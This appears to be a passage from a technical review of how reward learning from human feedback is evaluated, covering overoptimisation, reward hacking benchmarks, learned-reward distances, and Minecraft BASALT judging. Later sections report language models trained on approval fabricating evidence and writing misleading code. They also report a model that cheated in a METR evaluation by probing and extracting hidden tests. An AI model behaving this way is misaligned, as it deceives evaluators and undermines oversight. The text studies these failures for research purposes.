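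In a Pong experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start of training instead of throughout. Some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward network had captured only part of the true reward. Early clips come from a player who loses almost every point, so they probably contained many examples of losing and very few of scoring.

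An agent that rallies endlessly without scoring earns a true reward of zero, which is better than losing every point. Judged by true return alone, it would look half trained, and an experimenter might simply train it for longer. Its learned return would probably already be near the maximum, because it never loses a point and the learned reward only penalises losing. Collecting labels throughout training helps because each new habit appears in new clips, where the teacher can mark it down.

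### Gold reward models

Plots like these need a true return for every checkpoint, and paying people to supply one is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model, a large network that OpenAI had earlier fitted to human preferences. It served as the true reward, both labelling the comparisons and scoring the results. This design is circular in the same way as a simulated teacher, except that it uses a neural network instead of a formula.

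The task was to write a response to an instruction. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to fit smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each reward model by two methods, ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

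To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ is a response. It is 0 when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one would rarely have written. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000.

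With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas described the gold score relative to the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. In the best-of-$n$ formula, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the learned reward reduce it. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL of 4, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 responses, and the gain would be gone by a KL of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions on values up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, and they acknowledge that it probably fails there.

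Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise more. A KL penalty, a common safeguard that subtracts reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters.

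KL is a poor scale for comparing optimisers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. An experimenter with simulated robots can compare optimisers that share a frozen reward in the same way, by plotting true return against learned return.

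A widening gap between the two scores isn't by itself a sign of overoptimisation. Suppose the learned score $\hat X$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, all normally distributed. Picking behaviour with a high $\hat X$ partly means picking lucky noise, and the expected true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

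If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point of learned score brings half a point of true score, so the true score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues did observe falls, so their reward models must have had errors of another kind. Those errors may have been worst on unusual responses, which strong optimisation selects.

The gold model is an imperfect copy of people's preferences. The curves show where a policy diverges from the gold model, but they can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models, or cases where people approve of a wrong answer.

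### How many labels a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as a choice from a large pool of responses. The true rewards in the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, and each instruction makes a fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. However the learner uses the labels, its expected gain over the initial policy is at most

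$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ appears because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best response. The other term comes from the labels, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with the number of labels. With $p=1$ and no limit on $K$, the bound is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000.

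Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons would then raise the budget by only about 0.7. A larger budget risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. It explained 97% to 99% of the variance and fitted better than formulas in which performance grows linearly or with the square root of $M$. But the formula levels off and never declines, so it estimates the gain that a given number of labels can support, not the loss from optimising too far. Both studies also concern single responses. A robot or game agent acts for hundreds of steps and can reach situations that no labelled clip contained, so the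 studies' numbers shouldn't be applied to such tasks.

### Benchmarks with a known faulty reward

Some control tasks come with two reward functions so that experimenters can see the two returns diverge over long episodes. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite that Jan Leike and others published in 2017, was an early example. The agent trained on a visible reward, and the experimenter scored it on a hidden performance function. In one task, the agent has to water tomatoes, but stepping on a sprinkler square makes all of them look watered.

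*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a harder layout of the tomato task and three larger simulations, following a benchmark from 2022. "Reward hacking" is a common name for exploiting errors in a reward function.

| Task | Fault in the reward | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
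| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling cars that join a motorway | Counts the average speed of all vehicles | Blocks the slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast |
| Watering tomatoes | Gives reward at the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

The study compares its repair method with several others, including one that ignores the faulty reward and learns a new one from preferences. A simulated teacher provides the preferences by comparing complete trajectories, or long segments in the insulin task. The charts rescale true returns so that a modest reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. They cut off everything below −1, which can hide how badly an agent performed, but the appendix lists the raw returns.

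Agents that learned a reward from scratch often got worse after receiving more preferences, then better, then worse again. The study explains one such drop in the tomato task. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward was positive whenever the agent stood on a tomato square, but the true reward counts only the first visit, so the agent stayed on one tomato. Suppose there are nine tomatoes and 100 steps, and each reward is 1 when given. An agent that waters every tomato once and then stays off them earns 9 by either reward. An agent that reaches a tomato on its fifth step and stays there earns 96 in learned reward and 1 in true reward. Scoring both agents with the learned reward would show that the reward was at fault.

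The tomato task also shows how too little exploration can spoil a reward. One rival method corrected the faulty reward using preferences between trajectories of its own current agent. That agent headed straight for the sprinkler, passing three tomatoes on the way. The teacher preferred trajectories that watered more of these three, so the corrected reward rose around them, and later agents had even less reason to visit the rest of the grid. The paper's own method instead compares the current agent with the reference policy. It worked about as well when the reference policy was random, which suggests that variety in the comparisons mattered more than a skilled example.

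### Training a new agent on the finished reward

A high true return shows that the agent and its learned reward worked well together during training, but the same reward might not work for another agent. To test this, the experimenter can freeze the final reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and measure that agent's true return. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*.

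Their main test used HalfCheetah and a fixed 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher. They varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they earned higher true returns, but the new agents earned lower ones. Someone who looked only at the original agents would have picked the settings that produced the worst reward functions.

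McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips explain this. The program collected labels in 50 rounds, so the agent trained for 8 million steps took 160,000 steps between rounds, while the one trained for 1 million took 20,000. The agent trained for longer soon ran well, so nearly all of its labelled clips showed good running. The other agent's clips ranged from poor to good. A reward network fitted mostly to good running may distinguish fast from very fast but still give useless scores to a robot flailing on the ground, as every new agent does at first.

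The original agent learned its first steps from early versions of the reward, which were fitted to clips of its own clumsy behaviour, and it needed the later versions only for refinements. A new agent has to learn everything from the final version.

The second experiment shows another way for relearning to fail. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the true reward favours staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so few of the labelled clips showed the outside. With almost no data there, a reward network can assign some outside squares a higher reward than any inside square. The original agent may never reach these squares, but McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the final reward directly, and such a policy goes wherever the reward is highest.

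With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the agent that had trained alongside its reward. Averaging hardly changed the original agents' returns. Averaging helps the new policies because the networks make different errors where they have no data. If those errors are independent, averaging five networks cuts the standard deviation of the error by 55%, so a false peak is less likely to rise above the inside squares.

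A relearning run, like any other, can fail because of the learned reward or the optimiser, so the experimenter again needs both the learned return and the true return to tell which. If the new agent's learned return is at least as high as the original agent's but its true return is much lower, the learned reward is at fault. If its learned return is also lower, the optimiser may have failed, and the experimenter should try more seeds or longer training before concluding that the reward is at fault.

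*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* includes its own relearning test, in which new agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in the pandemic, traffic and insulin tasks. When the researchers trained them for longer than during the repair, true returns held steady or improved in the first two tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task. They advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. The test used only three seeds. The repair method also had some advantages over the one that McKinney and colleagues studied. It trains a fresh policy after every reward update, so its labels repeatedly cover what a fresh policy does. In these three tasks, those policies also start from the reference policy's weights. If the new agents did too, they skipped the stage in which an untrained agent flails.

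Whether a relearning failure matters depends on what the method is claimed to do. Someone who needs only one working policy can keep it and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards can't train new agents has learned a policy from preferences, so calling it reward learning is inaccurate. They also acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that remedies that worked on them, such as averaging several networks, may not work at a larger scale.

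### Why accurate predictions can still lead to bad behaviour

Relearning takes a lot of compute, and its result still depends on an optimiser. Other tests examine the learned reward directly. The most common is accuracy on held-out labels, which shows whether the network has learned a pattern or only memorised its training pairs. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the data for each reward network and adjusted the fitting procedure to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

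Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same held-out loss to withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was larger and the other was trained on more data. They found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss may therefore help rank similar reward models fitted to similar data, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a good policy.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 behaviours. The learned reward ranks 999 of them perfectly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is actually the worst. A random pair includes this behaviour only 0.2% of the time, so the learned reward predicts 99.8% of preferences correctly. With 500 held-out pairs, there is a 37% chance that none includes the worst behaviour, in which case the measured accuracy is 100%. But an optimiser that maximises this reward always chooses the worst behaviour, so its regret is as large as possible.

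A learned reward can also have low accuracy and lead to no regret. If it ranks the best of 1,000 behaviours first and the other 999 at random, its accuracy is barely above 50%, but the optimiser still chooses the best behaviour.

Accuracy is an average over the labelled clips, but the optimiser changes which behaviours occur. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learned reward's average absolute error on the data, and suppose the final policy produces no behaviour more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. The average error on the policy's behaviour is then at most $C\varepsilon$. In the example, the bad behaviour makes up one thousandth of the data and all of the final policy's behaviour, so $C$ is 1,000. An average error of 0.01 on the data would then allow an average error of 10 on the policy's behaviour.

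The looping tomato agent is a less artificial example. In many of the reward network's training pairs, the preferred trajectory visited tomato squares more often. A reward that counted visits would have predicted those labels well, and held-out pairs from the same trajectories couldn't have exposed the mistake. Labels on clips from the finished agent would be a better test, because they cover the behaviour that the optimiser produced.

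### Distances that ignore harmless differences

In a benchmark, the experimenter has the true reward and can compare it directly with the learned reward, without any policy. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because two rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same policies. One may be a positive multiple of the other, or they may differ by a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$.

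Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and others published in 2021, removes these differences first. It replaces each reward function $R$ with a standard form,

$$C_R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn from distributions that the experimenter chooses. If $R$ contains a shaping term, every $\Phi$ in this expression cancels. The same is true of a constant $b$ added to each step, since $b+\gamma b-b-\gamma b=0$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale, and converts it into a distance:

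$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the rewards differ only in harmless ways, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are opposites. It measures how closely the learned reward resembles the true one over the chosen transitions, which can't be determined from a single agent's return.

Even a small EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true reward depends on the choice of transitions, and a larger one doesn't always mean worse behaviour. In a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, McKinney and colleagues found that the distance began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but new agents trained on the learned reward didn't do noticeably worse. EPIC counts errors on all the chosen transitions, including those where an error can't change the best route. It also ignores any constant added to the reward, which is a mistake for tasks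 whose episodes vary in length.

Another weakness of EPIC is that it evaluates the reward for jumps between random states. Many of these jumps can't happen in the environment, and a learned network's output for an impossible jump is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues describe two later distances that build on EPIC. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to restrict the calculation to transitions that can occur. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) generalises both measures and has stronger theoretical guarantees. All three need the true reward, so researchers can use them to diagnose a method on a benchmark but not to check a learned reward for a task whose true reward has no formula.

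### Tests that need only preferences

The trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), which Calarina Muslimani and others proposed in 2025, needs neither the true reward nor any training. It measures how closely a candidate reward's ranking of trajectories matches the teacher's preferences, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), so it measures much the same thing as label accuracy. It is useful for rejecting a bad reward before anyone spends computing time on it, but it can't distinguish between two rewards that both rank the easy pairs correctly.

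Wang and colleagues designed the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) to make finer distinctions. It uses pairs of trajectories that start in the same state. The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one optimal policy and the rejected ones from one worse policy. It then builds a series of policies that leads from the worse policy to the better one.

1. From the preferred trajectories, the program estimates $Q^E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the optimal policy.
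2. It copies the rejected trajectories to get the first policy, $\pi_1$.
3. It improves the policy repeatedly by making actions with above-average values more likely:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(Q^E(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_k}[Q^E(s,a')]\big)\Big).$$

4. It keeps $K$ policies from this series, runs each one from the starting states in the data, and ranks them by their return under the candidate reward.
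5. It computes the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which it created the policies, and averages over the starting states.

$\alpha$ controls the size of each improvement. If the estimate of $Q^E$ is exact, each policy has a higher true return than the one before, so a good reward should rank them in that order. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and reversing the order lowers it to −1.

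The researchers tested the measures on five rewards whose quality they had set in advance: the true reward, the same reward with shaping, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated goal, and an uninformative reward. They ran the tests in HalfCheetah and in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The best score is 0 for STARC, which is a distance, and 1 for the other two measures.

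| Candidate reward | DoorKey: STARC | TAC | PPAC | HalfCheetah: STARC | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With shaping | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

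TAC gave the maximum score to every reward except the uninformative one. PPAC ranked the rewards in the expected order on both tasks. STARC should have given the shaped reward a distance of 0, so its results probably reflect errors in estimating the distance more than a flaw in the theory.

A reward that carries no information should rank policies more or less at random and score near 0, yet PPAC gave the uninformative rewards about −0.9 on both tasks. In DoorKey, where this reward was a constant, the reason may be that a better policy reaches the goal sooner and so collects a positive constant fewer times. PPAC would then have detected the same effect of episode length that lets agents in other tasks learn to survive from a constant reward. The score for HalfCheetah's random reward has no such obvious explanation, although a single random function could happen to rank the policies backwards.

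This evidence supports PPAC only under favourable conditions. The preferred trajectories came from well-trained agents, so the assumption of an optimal policy was nearly true, which is seldom the case in ordinary preference learning. The researchers also wrote all five rewards by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how PPAC would score a network fitted to a few hundred labels. They didn't train agents on these rewards to see whether the scores predict true returns. A small bonus might leave the best policy unchanged, in which case 0.64 would understate the quality of that reward.

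PPAC is efficient when there are many candidate rewards, because the same series of policies can be used to evaluate all of them. It can show whether a reward keeps increasing as behaviour improves from mediocre to expert, which neither a final return nor agreement on easy pairs can show. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward only within the range of the trajectories provided. A policy that stands on one tomato for 96 steps might never appear in the series, so a reward that favours it could still score close to 1.

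## Evaluating agents when no true reward can be computed

Some tasks, such as building a house that suits its village or answering a hard question truthfully, have no reward formula. Experimenters cannot report a true return on these tasks, so they usually ask people whether the trained agent did well.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that when human approval both trains and scores an agent, errors in training and evaluation are correlated. A fault that the teacher overlooks stays in the agent's behaviour, and a judge who resembles the teacher will probably overlook it too.

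Suppose a tenth of an agent's possible faults are invisible to anyone watching a video, and a viewer notices each of the others 90% of the time. A viewer then misses 19% of all faults. Now suppose training removes every fault that the teacher notices. More than half of the remaining faults are invisible. A new judge who is as careful as the teacher misses 57% of the remaining faults, because training has left the ones that people tend to miss.

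An evaluation can reveal more if it has less in common with the training signal. Experimenters can bring in new judges, set new tasks, give the judges information the teacher lacked, or use ratings that were not used in training.

### Fresh judges and the BASALT rankings

The smallest change is to recruit judges who gave no feedback during training and don't know which agent they are watching. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used outside judges to rank agents on four tasks in Minecraft: finding a cave, building a scenic waterfall and photographing it, penning farm animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of its village. Shah and colleagues deliberately chose tasks without reward functions. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it.

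Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the ranking worked. In each match, a judge who had the same task description watched videos of two agents in the same test world and decided which had done better. A program then turned thousands of verdicts into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ is

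$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts, $\varepsilon$ is the margin below which the judge calls a draw, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win raises the winner's $\mu$ and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected result changes both by more. In 2021, $\sigma$ was typically about 0.7 at the end, so two agents had to be about two points apart on a task before the organisers could be confident which was better.

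The organisers rescaled the scores on each task before averaging over the four. If $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entrants' scores on a task, a score of $x$ becomes

$$\frac{x-m}{\max(s,1)}.$$

The floor of 1 on the divisor keeps trivial differences between agents from deciding the outcome. If all the agents fail in much the same way and $s$ is 0.2, an agent 0.3 above the mean scores 0.3, whereas dividing by $s$ would give it 1.5.

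The top three teams in 2021 averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth only 0.05. Shah and colleagues concede that a second round of judging might have changed the order of the top three. The winner, KAIROS, came first because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. It scored between −0.23 and 0.15 on the other tasks. The scores depend on which agents took part, so they can't show whether agents improved from one year to the next.

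The 2022 organisers included two expert players and an agent that acted at random to make their scale easier to interpret. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores for these players and the random agent, among others.

| Entrant | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | Human | 2.43 |
| Expert player 1 | Human | 2.17 |
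| GoUp (first place) | Scripts combined with trained image detectors | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Copies actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward learned from preferences | −0.36 |
| Random agent | None | −1.35 |

Both experts were far ahead of every program. The random agent came last, as expected if the judges were paying attention. The organisers required judges to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify each verdict in writing. They threw out 417 answers for poor quality, which left 3,049 from 65 people. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of matches, depending on the task, compared with 80% in 2021. Agents may have become easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also switched to a different pool of judges.

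An agent can do a task well, and so rank high, without learning from feedback. GoUp built its houses with hard-coded sequences of actions. KAIROS, which had also won in 2021 with a partly scripted agent, switched to learning from human preferences in 2022 and finished level with the plain imitation baseline. That baseline serves as a control, and the comparison gives no sign that the preferences helped. But the rules allowed only ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks, so this was a hard test.

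Diagnosing a failure is also harder without a true return. NotYourRL, a team in the 2021 contest, trained a reward network that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but the network didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team had run out of time to collect human preferences, so it generated preferences by rule, ranking human recordings above the agent's clips and later clips above earlier ones. The team suspected that these clips were easy to tell apart but contained little information about the task. It couldn't check this by comparing learned and true returns, as it could have on a benchmark with a true reward.

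A single verdict can also hide what went wrong. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) built the *BEDD* dataset from the 2022 judging and analysed the judges' answers to further questions about each match. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs. In the cave task, it went to places likely to have caves but often failed to find one, so it may have been poor at recognising them. A success rate would not have shown the problems with the waterfall locations and photographs, and an overall ranking would not have shown those or the problem with finding caves.

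Pairwise judging also favours reliable agents over agents with higher average scores. Casper and colleagues make this point about training on comparisons, but it also applies to evaluation. Suppose agent A always builds a house worth 1 point, while agent B builds one worth 10 points in 40% of attempts and nothing otherwise. B averages 4 points, but A wins 60% of the matches. If the size of the difference matters, judges should rate each attempt as well as choose a winner.

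The BASALT ranking is much stronger evidence than Christiano and colleagues' video of a backflipping robot, which doesn't show how often the robot succeeds or how it compares with other agents. Christiano and colleagues could have produced evidence like BASALT's by recording a fixed number of attempts, publishing all of them, and asking outside judges to compare them with attempts by a scripted robot and by an agent trained on shuffled labels.

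### Scripted probes and live interaction

New judges may still overlook the same errors as the teacher. A scripted probe replaces the judge with a program that detects success on a narrow task. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind combined probes with two kinds of human evaluation. Their agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D world where a person asks a question or gives an instruction, such as to put a tissue roll in the bath.

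The agents first learned by imitating people. Annotators then watched recordings of 364,690 episodes and placed 5.1 million marks at moments of progress or setback. The researchers used these marks to train a reward network to score the later of two moments in an episode higher than the earlier one if the mark between them was positive, and lower if it was negative. Finally, they trained the agents by reinforcement learning on this reward while continuing the imitation training.

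Six probes tested skills such as lifting an object, counting, and placing one object next to another. Code generated the instructions and detected success, and the agent never received these results as reward. On the placement probe, the agent trained on human feedback succeeded about twice as often as one trained by imitation alone.

The researchers also trained a separate agent on the probes' own success signals. It did well on the probes but poorly when people judged it on ordinary requests. Training on six fixed kinds of instruction had evidently not prepared it for the variety of things people ask for. Hand-written checks are also brittle and take a lot of work, so Abramson and colleagues used them mainly for quick feedback during development.

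Their second test used 162 scenarios from recordings of people trying to challenge an agent. The program replays each scenario up to a chosen point, then lets the new agent continue alone for a fixed time. The researchers generated ten continuations per scenario for each agent, and people judged each one a success or a failure. This gives a fairly precise estimate of an agent's success rate. At 80%, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point if all of an agent's 1,620 attempts were independent, and about 3 if attempts at the same scenario always had the same outcome.

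*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), which introduced this test, reports that the test's rankings correlate well with those from live interaction. Every agent starts from the same scenarios, which researchers can reuse for later agents. But nobody answers the agent once it takes over, even if it sensibly asks "which cup?"

In the third test, people gave instructions to an agent for five minutes and reported whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent trained on feedback succeeded in 89% of interactions, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper prints both figures). This test is the closest of the three to actual use, but also to the training signal, because people's approval decides the score. People also choose their own instructions, so two agents may face tasks of different difficulty unless the experimenter assigns agents at random and runs many sessions.

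### Judges who know more than the teacher

New judges may not be enough to catch an agent's mistakes, as a robot hand described by Casper and colleagues shows. People trained it to grasp an object by judging two-dimensional images of its attempts. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same to them as a grasp. New judges watching from the same camera would also have approved, however many there were. A judge with a second camera would have seen the problem, and a program that measured the distance from the hand to the object would have detected it.

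Learning from human feedback is now used mainly to train language models, whose answers can also hide faults. A reader with three minutes to check an answer may not notice that a quotation is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such faults harder to catch. They used tasks with known correct answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

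One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a person had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Groups of three to five readers without a time limit had already established the correct answers. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program, and an experienced Python programmer had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run tests.

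For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to learn a reward from them, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

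Forty-five evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives the changes.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
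| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but someone who measured only approval would have reported an improvement each time. In the first case, evaluators ended up wrong more often than they would have been by chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

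The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they passed a smaller share of the APPS tests than the untrained model's programs (26.8% compared with 58.3%). The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

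Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. These controls show that the training procedure could improve performance on the tasks, so the approval-based rewards were at fault. The study used two tasks, small models that are now old, and evaluators under time pressure, so its percentages may not apply to current systems.

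More time doesn't always help people find errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A checker may need extra information, such as the view from a second camera or the results of tests that the teacher never ran.

### Withheld tests that still need judgement

For programs, the standard way to give the checker more information is to train on some tests and withhold the rest for scoring. The APPS experiment used the full set of tests as the true reward and the two visible tests as the teacher.

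The gap between the pass rates on the visible tests and the full set can mislead, because the visible tests may be easier. Suppose a model passes the visible tests on 40% of problems and the full set on 20% before training, then 70% and 22% after training. The final gap is 48 points, but 20 of those were there before training. The 28-point increase is the useful figure because it measures how much of the apparent progress was limited to the tests the model trained on.

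The design also assumes that the model can't find out what the withheld tests contain. In a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) found that the model sometimes could. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

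METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
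| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the largest is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules, but may underestimate what the model could do if it had tried honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it avoided. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

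METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who publishes a single score from withheld tests also has to decide how to count cheating, and should report both the rule used and the results under the alternatives.

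All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. If METR detects less cheating in a later model, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR raises this worry about misbehaviour in general, and says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't resolve it because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem. If developers train a model not to do what their monitors catch, a low count from those monitors is weak evidence of good behaviour.

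### Estimating people's ratings from logged episodes

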